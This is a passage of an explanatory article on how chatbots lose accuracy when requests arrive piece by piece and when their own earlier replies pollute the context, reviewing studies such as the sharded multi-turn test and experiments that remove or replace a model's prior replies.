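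Larger models from the same period did much better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every addition problem right. GPT-4o's score on school maths problems fell from 87.8% to 80.8%, but Gemini's rose. The published figures for Claude are identical for two unrelated tasks, probably by mistake, so they are best ignored.

The researchers also had Mistral recite the evidence and then solve the problem from that recitation alone. With 26,250 tokens of filler, its score on the maths problems rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. Models that reason before they answer may get some of the same benefit by restating the relevant facts, although the long text remains in their context.

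### Where the leading models stand in late 2026

Finding one planted sentence is largely a solved problem. Earlier models failed even at this, according to *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), a Stanford project that compares models on long inputs. By the time of Chroma's report, leading models had near-perfect scores on the standard version of the test. Newer benchmarks therefore require models to combine information from different places.

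One of them, AA-LCR, has models answer questions about sets of documents that total 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, for example by comparing figures across several companies' reports. When Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing company, introduced it in August 2025, the best model was OpenAI's o3, with 69.3%. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, Kimi K3 leads with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3%. The gain of 19 points in little more than a year is big, but it is only approximate because the benchmark changed versions in between.

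Models do less well when they have to collect everything relevant. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests them on long, fragmented medical records, and an answer passes only if it is complete and doesn't contradict the record. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both at 41.7%. These leading models rarely contradict the record, but they often leave out something that belongs in the answer. The best accuracy score is 98.9%, while the best completeness score is 64.8%. The test has no version with short records for comparison, so some omissions may reflect the difficulty of the medical judgement more than the length of the records.

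Results at a million tokens are harder to find. The website Agentpedia reports scores from Anthropic's own system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which predate the current 5.2 models. In one test, GraphWalks, the input describes a large network of connected points, and the model has to trace paths through it. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, while the older Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. Hong and colleagues note that a longer input in this test also means a bigger network, which makes the task itself harder. On a simpler GraphWalks task, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

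In the document test by Gollapudi and colleagues, the accuracy of Gemini-3-flash, one of Google's faster models, fell from 95.0% with 500 documents to 16.2% with 10,000. Many of the added documents were close but wrong matches. The accuracy of a conventional search system that never reads the documents together fell almost as far, from 95.5% to 20.2%. Most of Gemini's decline could therefore come from the growing number of near-matches rather than the length of the input.

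Ordinary chats are usually much shorter than the tests that produced these late-2026 scores. The data analysts' sessions with ChatGPT described earlier contained about 10,000 tokens of text, the bottom of AA-LCR's range. At that length, a leading model should seldom miss a clearly stated fact just because of the surrounding text. The risk is greater with the smaller models that many free users get, and in conversations that contain several versions of the same fact. Even a short chat can go wrong if the user gives the request a piece at a time.

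## Why requests given piece by piece go wrong

Even a short conversation can go wrong. People often open with a rough request and fill in the details over the next few messages. Chatbots handle such requests much less accurately than the same requests written out in one message.

In one school maths problem, Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? He loses 8 an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. Good models solve about nine in ten problems like this when they get the whole problem at once.

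Suppose the user instead opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then supplies one detail per message, mentioning the melting last. Once the chatbot has the hourly rate and the target, it may well answer 3 hours, which is correct given those facts. When the user brings up the melting, the chatbot has to discard that answer and recalculate, but the transcript it works from now contains the wrong answer as well as the facts.

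The example comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025). Most later work on this failure builds on that study, which the machine-learning conference ICLR named one of its outstanding papers of 2026.

### The sharded test

Laban and colleagues took about 600 complete requests from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces, which they call shards. The first shard gives the overall goal, and each of the others adds a detail. In a sharded conversation, the user reveals at most one shard per message, and by the end the model has all the information in the original request.

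The requests covered six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, sending commands to other software, solving school maths problems, writing captions for tables, and summarising about 20 documents with citations. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user. It had the whole request and chose whichever shard fitted the conversation best, so if the model under test asked about the melting, it would get an answer. Nobody told the model under test that more details were coming. The conversation ended when that model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out. If it made several attempts, the best one counted, which gave it more chances than it had with a single message.

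The researchers also tested the models with the original request in a single message and, separately, with all the shards as a list in a single message. The list was a check on the splitting, because if the shards had lost or garbled something, models would do badly with the list too.

The experiment covered fifteen models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the best. Running each request ten times in each format produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations. All were under 20,000 tokens and most were under 8,000, so a full context window can't explain the results.

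### Average, aptitude and unreliability

Chance plays a part in a model's choice of words, so the same request can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Laban and colleagues gave each run a score *S* from 0 to 100 and calculated three figures from the ten runs of each request:

- average performance: *P* = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*₁₀) / 10
- aptitude: *A* = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability: *U* = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

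Aptitude is roughly how well a model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap in score between a good run and a bad one. The researchers then averaged each figure over all the requests.

Two models can have the same average for different reasons. Suppose both average 60 on ten pass-or-fail requests. The first always solves the same six and never solves the other four, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The second never solves one request and solves each of the other nine in six or seven runs out of ten, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

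### What happened to the scores

Every model did worse on every task when the request came piece by piece. On average, models lost 39% of the score they had with the full request. When one message listed all the pieces, they kept 95.1% of that score, so the new wording explains little of the loss. The 95.1% is slightly high because the researchers had already dropped any request whose listed version scored less than 80% of the original in trial runs, but it is still far above the 61% that models kept when the pieces came separately.

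GPT-4.1's scores show the pattern on each task:

| Task | Full request | Shards in one message | One shard at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Software commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Stronger models lost about as large a share of their scores as weaker ones when requests came piece by piece. GPT-4.1 kept 61.8% of the score it got when given the whole request at once, and Llama-3.1-8B kept 62.5%. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer, lost about as much as the other models.

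Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For a typical request, about 50 points separated a model's good runs from its bad ones. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly keep the ability to do the task but become inconsistent. Their measure makes this conclusion rather easy to reach, because on a pass-or-fail task, a model that goes from ten successes in ten runs to two still has an aptitude of 100. A small fall in aptitude means that the model can still succeed now and then, but someone who has the conversation once may get one of the failures.

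Accounts of the study give different headline numbers, partly because the paper itself is inconsistent. The 2025 version gives an average drop of 35% in its opening figure and 39% in the text. The conference version, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), gives 39% in both places, but its figure shows a 15% fall in aptitude and its text gives 16%. Both versions also report a fall from 90% to 65%, which can't be the average over all six tasks, since even Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 78 on the full requests. The 39% drop does match the published scores.

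### Four habits that go with failure

Laban and colleagues searched the finished conversations for behaviour that went with low scores, and propose four causes.

The first reason is that models answer too early. In the coding and maths conversations, models that first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. On the other four tasks, models nearly always attempted an answer straight away, so early and late attempts couldn't be compared.

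Models also relied on their earlier attempts, and their answers grew longer as the models revised them. When a request was split across several messages, the final answers were 20% to 300% longer than when the same request came in one message. Even the correct programs were longer, averaging 850 characters instead of 668.

Third, models tended to neglect the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents with each message, and the model's citations showed which ones it had used. By the eighth message, 20% of citations were to the newest documents, compared with 8% to those from the second or third message. The effect was weaker in better models.

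The last problem is wordiness. On five of the six tasks, models scored higher in conversations where their replies were shortest. When writing Python functions, they averaged 55.3 with the shortest replies and 42.5 with the longest. The exception was software commands, where the shortest replies did worst. Long replies probably contain more guesses about things the user hasn't specified, and the model may later treat those guesses as part of the request.

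All this evidence comes from sorting conversations after the fact. The researchers didn't test whether making a model wait improved its answers, and some requests may make both early guesses and wrong answers more likely. Telling models in advance that the details would arrive gradually raised scores by only about 1%, but that doesn't show whether the models waited.

### Fewer pieces, less randomness

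Giving one detail per message is extreme, so the researchers also varied the number of pieces. They took 31 requests that could each be split into eight and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in one piece, two pieces, and so on up to eight. With just two pieces instead of one, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points to 49, and its aptitude fell from 100 to 87.

Laban and colleagues infer that the number of pieces hardly matters and that a model is reliable only when the user gives it everything at once. Their figures are less clear-cut, since GPT-4o's unreliability kept rising after the jump at two pieces, reaching 71 points at eight. They point out that requests with eight parts are harder than most in the study, which had three to five parts. The jump at two pieces might be smaller for a simpler request.

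The researchers then tried to remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At a temperature of 0, a model nearly always picks the most probable token. Setting it to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the full request came in one message. In sharded conversations, unreliability stayed at about 30 points, even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. Models aren't perfectly repeatable even at 0, and one different word in an early reply can change the user's next message and everything after it.

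Models do some tasks no worse when the request arrives in pieces. In a separate test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received a German document two sentences at a time and had to translate everything so far into English. Neither model did worse than with the whole document. A new sentence adds to a translation but leaves the earlier sentences mostly unchanged, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the entire answer. Laban and colleagues therefore expect the biggest losses on tasks where the model has to produce something fairly complex and each new detail affects all of it. Planning a trip on a budget and much programming fit that description.

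### Newer models

Early in 2026, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and on Python tasks some models lost only 10% to 20%. The test splits up the information without making the conversation very long, although the article's headline attributes the loss to chatting "too long".

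Two members of the original team then made the simulated user less predictable in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026). The user revealed new details, revised earlier ones, and switched tasks while keeping some of the details. For example, someone looking for a restaurant in New York might add that they are vegan, change New York to Brooklyn, or move on to booking a table. Each kind of change happened twice, which made seven user messages including the opening request. The conversation always ended on the original benchmark request, so the researchers could mark the last answer with the benchmark's own checker.

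These are the scores for five of the nine models, first with the request in one message and then with all the changes:

| Model | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
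| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

Models that get nearly every school maths problem right miss about one in five after a few changes of direction. The software scores are harder to interpret. There were only 50 repair tasks, so Gemini's two-point drop is a single task. The zeros for GPT-5.1 and two models not in the table are weak evidence of how well they understood the user. GPT-5.1 used up its allowance of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching through files, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 were allowed 200.

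Tack and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately. On maths, GPT-5.5 scored 96.0 when the user only revealed details, 97.0 when the user only revised them, and 87.5 when the user only switched tasks, so most of its loss in maths came from switching. In the search task, revealing details did more harm, lowering GPT-5.5's score from 65 to 46, while switching lowered it only to 62.

Other groups have found larger losses just from revealing details piece by piece. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran the four pass-or-fail tasks from the original test. GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% with the full request and 48.5% with the shards. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a reasoning model, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. On maths alone, GPT-5.2 fell from 94.5% to 69.6%. The researchers had put the shards in a logical order, so a jumbled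 sequence can't explain these losses.

That is hard to reconcile with the maths test by Tack and colleagues, in which GPT-5.5 lost only three points on problems from the same collection. The protocols may explain some of the difference. In the milder test, the user added details only twice after the opening message and introduced them with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which may prompt a model to reconsider. In the harsher one, almost every detail arrived separately. None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the size of the problem in the current leading models is unknown.

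### Chatbots that look things up

Many chatbots now search for documents before they answer, and a vague first message leads to a vague search. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, adapted the sharded test to measure this, using 750 questions that require several linked facts. For example, a user might describe a programme as the work of "whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire", and the model must first identify that person. They simulated 1.5 million conversations across ten models, seven search methods and a version with no search.

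Answers were 11.7% worse on average when the user gave the clues one at a time, even though each search used everything the user had said so far. When the search used only the latest message, the loss was 16.3%. Unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. The original study found changes in the same direction, but its losses were much larger.

Handa and Azad also separated the effect of rewording from the effect of spreading the clues over several messages. With a simple keyword search, rewording the question as a list of clues lowered the score by 11.7 points out of 100. Sending the clues one by one recovered 5.2 of those points, because each message triggered another search and another chance to find the right document. Without any search, the score fell by 4 points, 2.5 from rewording and 1.5 from spreading the clues. Scores may drop less for short factual answers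 than for programs because there is less to rebuild.

Even in pairs of conversations where the search found every document the model needed, answers were 11.6 points worse when the clues arrived separately.

Some models lost much more than others when a question arrived in pieces. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that OpenAI gives free ChatGPT users, had the highest scores, and its average fell 5.4 points. Google's Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small model, started lower and lost only 0.7 points, although its unreliability nearly doubled.

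*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) studies agents, which are models that use other software to carry out requests. Each of its 2,620 problems opens with a request that leaves out something essential, such as "I heard there's a big game coming up soon." The agent has to find out that the user means a Lakers basketball game in October. Two more requests follow, both building on the conversation so far.

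Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the nine agents, resolved 69.6% of the individual requests but all three in only 39.8% of conversations. If success on each request were independent, it would have resolved all three about 34% of the time (0.696³), so the low figure is mostly due to ordinary failures adding up. All nine agents did worse on the later requests than on the first. Opus resolved 74.7% of first requests, 65.4% of second and 68.6% of third.

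Unlike the sharded test, ToolTurns has no version with everything in one message, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the conversation. Results on the later requests may also look worse than they were, because the language model that judged them was given only the evidence gathered for the current request and could mark an agent down for correctly reusing something it had found earlier.

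### Can't do it, or doesn't know what the user means?

Liu and colleagues accept that the losses are real but disagree about the cause. In their view, models remain perfectly able to do the tasks and fail because they misjudge what the user wants. They write the chance of a given reply as a sum over everything the user might mean:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

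The first factor is how well the model carries out a clear request, and the second is how well it works out what the request is. Suppose a model solves 95% of clear problems but identifies the right problem only 60% of the time, and never gets the right answer when it misidentifies the problem. Its score is 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%, and most of its failures come from misidentifying the problem.

On this account, answering early is reasonable, because developers train chatbots to be helpful and most people would rather have a provisional answer than a string of questions. The model fills in missing details with what an average user would probably want. When the user adds another fragment without objecting, the model may treat that as approval of its answer so far. Liu and colleagues argue that a bigger model would only get better at guessing what the average user wants, and that neither size nor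 better training can close the gap alone.

Their main evidence comes from a remedy in which a second model, the Mediator, rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which then goes to the chatbot. The Mediator follows a short list of rules that another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with the full requests that had worked. It raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5% to 72.6%, DeepSeek's from 60.8% to 81.9%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6% to 73.9%. On GPT-4o-mini, a summary of the conversation reached only 54.7% and a memory system that stores facts only 56.5%, which suggests that forgotten facts weren't the main problem.

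They also argue that if ability were the problem, better models would lose less performance. They cite a "relative performance degradation" of about 60% in the original results for models of every size, but 60% is the share of performance that models kept, so the loss was about 40%. The loss was similar for large and small models, but this would also be true if all of them had the same bad habit.

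By the last message of a sharded conversation, the model has all the information, and the same shards in a single list are enough for 95% of the full score. This gives Laban's side a good reply to Liu and colleagues, who describe the model as short of information. That description is accurate halfway through the conversation, but by the end the model is failing to put together facts that are all in the context. The Mediator supports this reading, since it is also a language model and works from the same conversation. If it can reconstruct the request, a better chatbot could presumably do so itself.

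The remedy also changes more than one thing. One of Liu and colleagues' published rules requires the Mediator to take details only from the user and ignore the chatbot's replies. The experiment therefore can't show whether the improvement comes from stating more clearly what the user wants or from removing the chatbot's own wrong answers.

Tack and colleagues found some evidence for each side. When they had GPT-5.1 state what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after the user added two details, but only 82% after the user switched tasks twice. So models do sometimes lose track of the request. But even when the user restated the exact current request every time, GPT-5.5 scored lower on database queries than it did with a single message, so misjudged intent can't be the whole explanation.

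The claim that training can't fix the problem looks too strong. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded models during training both for correct answers and for holding back an answer. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) lists this kind of training among the methods that reduce the loss. Rewarding a model for waiting changes how it handles an incomplete request, and both sides think the problem starts there. In practice, they disagree largely about whether to call a poor guess at someone's meaning a lack of ability.

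### Simulated users and real ones

Nearly all of these results depend on language models that play the user, and such a model may not behave much like a person even when it follows its instructions. In the original study, GPT-4o-mini played the user and followed its instructions well. Laban and colleagues read a sample of the conversations and found that its mistakes, and those of the software that marked the answers, had put the tested model at a disadvantage in less than 2% of them.

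Real users often leave out details. Laban and colleagues cite a study in which people had a complete question in front of them, put it to a chatbot in their own words, and included all the information only 34% of the time. The simulated user, by contrast, states its goal clearly at the start, eventually supplies every detail, and never changes the request or gives up. Laban and colleagues therefore think that real conversations probably go worse than their test.

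Chatbots may also do better in real conversations than in the test. The simulated user moves on to the next detail even after a wrong answer, but a person who sees "3 hours" may reply that the chatbot has forgotten the melting. People may also put the details they care about most in the first message, while the test spreads them out regardless of importance.

Some of the details that a simulated user holds back hardly matter. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) had eight people check generated conversations for a similar test, in which each conversation came with a list of the details a model needed before it could answer. They found that the lists often included details that only confirmed what anyone would have assumed. A model that answers without waiting for those hasn't made a mistake. The researchers corrected the lists and cut the collection from 504 conversations to 423.

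The simulators can also write poorly. Gholami and colleagues had a language model check 1,272 messages from their simulated user, and it flagged 43% for faults such as repeating earlier messages or ignoring what the agent had just said. When people compared 120 messages that had been rewritten with the originals, without knowing which was which, they preferred the rewritten version 63% of the time.

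The original study also used only English and only tasks with answers that software could score, so it doesn't cover someone who develops a short story with a chatbot without a finished request in mind. Its figures are better evidence that models mishandle scattered details than of how often this happens to people. To measure that, researchers would need real users to make the same requests both all at once and piece by piece, which none of these studies did.

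## How a chatbot's earlier replies mislead its later ones

Context pollution can come from the user, like the old budget of 1,500 euros, or from the chatbot, like the wrong answer about Jay's snowballs. Much of it comes from the chatbot, because the chatbot usually writes most of the text in a conversation.

A model continues the text it is given, so its earlier replies serve as detailed examples of what the conversation seems to call for, such as a particular programming language, answer length or set of assumptions. If those replies are based on a misreading, the user's correction may be a single sentence in a context that still contains several paragraphs of the mistake.

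*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which GPT-5.2 wrote code for a chart in an Android app. The code loaded parts of a charting library from locations that don't exist. The user objected and pasted in a correct example. GPT-5.2 replied "You're right" and fixed the function names, but kept the invented locations. When the researchers removed its earlier replies and had it answer the same message again, it got the locations right.

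*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how seeing an earlier answer affects a model's willingness to change it. A model answered a question, received advice and could then change its answer. It did so 33.2% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 17.2% when the answer was visible. Seeing the answer again gave the model no new information about the question, although keeping a first answer is not a mistake when that answer is right.

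A mistake can still mislead a model that has recognised it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) put a wrong draft in models' context and had them combine given numbers to make 24. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, did much worse with the draft than without it, even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In such cases, Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft.

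### The pollution inequality

Let *U* stand for all the user's messages so far and *A* for the chatbot's earlier replies. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) states context pollution as an inequality:

p(correct | *U*, *A*) < p(correct | *U*)

The left side is the probability of a correct reply when the model gets the whole conversation, and the right side is the probability when it gets only the user's messages. The inequality describes an average over many conversations, so it can fail in individual ones. It would never hold for an ideal reasoner, which could ignore any unhelpful earlier reply.

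Whether the inequality holds depends on what the user asks for. A self-contained turn is a user message that the model can answer without its earlier replies. The last message about Jay is self-contained because the user has by then supplied every fact in the problem. A referential turn depends on something that only the earlier replies contain, such as "Make the second paragraph shorter" when the chatbot wrote the paragraph. Without *A*, the model has no paragraph to shorten, so p(correct | *U*) falls close to zero and the inequality reverses.

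The same paper tested the removal of a chatbot's earlier replies, a method called assistant omission, at two extremes. In 107 database problems from the sharded test, the user's messages contained all the information needed. GPT-5.4-mini solved 56.1% of these problems with the whole conversation and 69.2% with its own replies removed. In the other test, a customer-service agent had to fix a phone fault by running diagnostic tools, and only the agent's side of the transcript recorded the results. Three models succeeded in 68.4%, 70.2% and 78.9% of cases with the full transcript. All three scored zero with the agent's side removed, because they repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps.

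The result of zero slightly understates how well omission can work, because removing the agent's side deleted the tool results as well as the agent's own comments. A chatbot could keep the tool results and drop only the comments. Still, it's worth checking what else would be lost before deleting a chatbot's replies.

### Real conversations without the full replies

Huang and colleagues studied 350 real conversations, 200 from WildChat and 150 from ShareLM, both public collections of chats. Each conversation had 5 to 10 exchanges, which is long for WildChat. They used keywords to pick conversations about maths, coding, science, business, education and creative writing.

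The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models, Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. From the second user message onward, each model replied once with the full conversation as context and once with each of four reduced versions. GPT-5 then compared each reduced-context reply with the full-context one, with the two shown in random order, and picked a winner or declared a tie. It did this once for quality and once for staying on topic.

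| What the model received with the new message | Models with comparable quality | Models that stayed on topic comparably |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier user messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Earlier user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing else | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" is a generous standard here, because it includes cases where the full conversation reliably won, as long as the gap between the two confidence intervals was no more than 10 percentage points. But the summaries often beat the full replies outright, and both the summaries and the single previous exchange used about an eighth of the text.

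Summaries also made the new replies about 25% shorter, because the models repeated less earlier material. In one conversation, a user asked for a short test function that split text in a new way. The model wrote the function when it was given summaries, but when it was given the full history, it instead reused a program from the first exchange almost unchanged.

In the main experiment, the full replies came from whichever chatbot the person had originally used, often GPT-4. The models were therefore reading another model's words, a disadvantage they wouldn't have in an ordinary chat. When Huang and colleagues put each model's own replies into the history instead, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did better without them. On average, Qwen3-4B still wrote better answers with the full conversation, and so did GPT-5.2, which was the strongest of the four models.

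### How many turns need the earlier replies

Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the later user messages into three kinds. It classified 36.4% as new requests that made sense on their own, 30.5% as concrete feedback, such as a request to use Python instead of Java, and 33.1% as messages that referred back without concrete feedback, such as "The second one is wrong".

The 36.4% figure probably undercounts the messages a model can answer without its earlier replies, because it includes only messages that are clear without any earlier text, even the user's own. A request to switch from Java to Python isn't counted, for example, but a model can answer it from scratch if the user described the program in an earlier message. The researchers read 50 follow-ups that the model had answered better without its earlier replies and found that many were like this.

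For the remaining messages, the old replies matter. On follow-ups of both kinds, omitting those replies won only about 30% of comparisons for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Qwen3-4B. Because follow-ups are more common than turns that stand alone, a smaller loss on them can cancel the benefit on the others. If omission raised accuracy by 10 points on the 36.4% of turns that stand alone, an average loss of 5.7 points on the other 63.6% would cancel the gain.

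Developers could try to include a chatbot's earlier replies only on turns when it needs them. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict this for GPT-5.2. Using the classifier kept over 99% of the model's full-context performance but saved only 13% of the tokens. The classifier's predictions were weak, and no single feature of a conversation reliably showed whether the earlier replies would help.

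### What carries over

To estimate how common pollution is, Huang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 729 replies that GPT-5.2 had written in 150 WildChat conversations. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%), and 39.3% of the conversations had at least one flagged reply. The examples below come from several models.

| Kind of pollution | Replies flagged | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent override | 39 | The user asks the model to reflect on its Python tutorial, and it writes the tutorial again |
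| Code carryover | 30 | A setting from one plotting method appears in the code for another |
| Factual carryover | 27 | The model wrongly lists *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels with child narrators, then repeats this in an abstract |
| Reasoning carryover | 6 | A rambling list of about 30 points in the model's reasoning grows to more than 50 two turns later |
| Formula carryover | 1 | The model reuses its own formula and gets the meaning of one term backwards |

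The paper opens with an example of code carryover. A user asked GPT-5.2 for a function that plots data with UMAP, a method for showing complicated data as points on a flat map. GPT-5.2 wrote one that compared data points by Jaccard distance, which suits yes-or-no data. The user later wrote "Use TSNE instead", meaning t-SNE, another method of the same kind. GPT-5.2 rewrote the function for t-SNE but kept the Jaccard setting. Without its earlier replies in the context, it wrote t-SNE code with the standard settings.

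The t-SNE implementation in the Python library scikit-learn accepts Jaccard distance, which may well be the better choice for yes-or-no labels. Huang and colleagues call the setting a bug because they say the usual scikit-learn solver can't work with it. The setting plainly came from the earlier reply, but it probably did no harm. GPT-5 rated the reply that used it 3 out of 10 for quality and the version written without the history 8, though the setting may not explain the difference.

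A maths example is more convincing. Over several messages, the user says that a tree is 80 feet tall, that John can use 80% of it, and that he cuts this part into 4-foot logs, makes 5 planks from each log and sells each plank for $1.20. John therefore earns $96. When Qwen3-4B had only the height, it assumed that the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated its volume. The made-up width would have cancelled out later, but the model got the volume slightly wrong, and each reply built on the figure in the one before. It ended with 16.3 logs, 81.5 planks and $97.80. When its earlier replies were removed from the conversation, it got $96.

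To test whether length alone caused some of the pollution, the researchers also took the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, from Wikipedia or random code, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Claude found no pollution in any of the new replies. This makes length an unlikely cause, although some replies would probably have been clean on a second attempt anyway, and a Wikipedia passage contains no wrong plot or faulty program to copy. In one reply, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier "unrelated garbage text", which the researchers had inserted.

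### How far to trust the judges

Nearly all the evidence from real conversations rests on one model's judgment of another's reply. One of the researchers scored 80 of GPT-5's comparisons by hand, and the scores matched GPT-5's on quality in 74 and on staying on topic in 75. That is good agreement, but it comes from one person, who was also an author. For the 14.3% figure, the researchers reviewed some of the replies Claude had flagged. This can catch false alarms but not missed cases, and the t-SNE example suggests that even reviewed cases can be wrong.

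A judge that reads the whole conversation also reads the material that may have misled the chatbot. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a judge that saw only the user's messages, and leaving out the chatbot's earlier replies then often did about as well as keeping them. But this judge can't see the text that some requests refer to. If the user wrote "make it shorter", for example, it can't tell whether the chatbot shortened the original or made up something new.

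Judge models can also disagree about the same replies. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tested AC3, a method that rebuilds the request from the user's messages, on WildChat. AC3 beat omission by a wide margin with GPT-5-mini as the judge, but three other judge models preferred omission in one check, so the result is weak evidence of what users would prefer.

### Changing the replies and running the conversation again

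*What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, from September 2026, examined whether a chatbot's earlier replies cause its later failures. It used the sharded test, which has known answers and so doesn't need a judge's opinion. The researchers started with 2,973 finished conversations from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They kept the user's messages, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again.

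The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100, but the change varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 22.3 points when the task was to send commands to other software and fell by 13.3 points for Python functions. Four of the models improved, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points.

On the pass-or-fail tasks, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, raising the overall success rate from 69% to 75%. Some of these changes were luck. To measure how much, the researchers compared the edit with a plain second attempt on 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, chosen mainly because they had gone badly. The edited versions scored 35.8 points higher. The researchers also tested 264 conversations from all five models and found that repeating the neutral word to match the original reply's length gave almost the same improvement as using it once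 (6.8 points against 6.9), so the shorter context didn't cause the improvement.

The researchers then took 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version, replaced one reply at a time and let the rest of the conversation run again. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement raised the final score. Each conversation got about six tries, which raised that percentage. Of the individual replacements, about 32% helped, 11% hurt and 58% changed nothing. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation made almost no difference, so dropping the oldest or newest replies wouldn't reliably remove the harmful ones.

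*Agentic Context Management* reached a similar result with smaller pieces of text. Its researchers removed 111 passages, one at a time, from chatbot replies in 30 sharded conversations. Most passages were harmless, and a few caused most of the harm. Removing the average passage had almost no effect, but sixteen of the removals changed accuracy by 25 points or more, up or down, where chance alone would have produced about nine such changes.

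In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of removing a model's earlier replies and of planting a wrong guess among them. The models had to identify an object or a moment in a video from clues that arrived one per message, with the video frames in view throughout. Removing the earlier replies raised accuracy in all six models, by 2.4 to 12.1 points. Planting a wrong guess lowered it in all six, by 2.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 28.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Even with the replies removed, accuracy stayed below the level reached when all the clues came in a single message. Repeating the whole question at the end also helped, which suggests that scattering the clues lowers accuracy too.

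Their study also gives a reason for caution about neutral replies, because replacing the chatbot's replies with "Noted." helped four models but cut the accuracy of Kimi-VL-A3B from 20.8% to 7.9%. A model may copy the pattern of one-word replies. Something similar could explain part of DeepSeek's loss in the "Acknowledged" experiment, in which case the original replies were less useful than the loss suggests. That experiment also kept the user's messages fixed, although a person who got "Acknowledged" five times in a row would surely have written something else.

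### Are better models immune?

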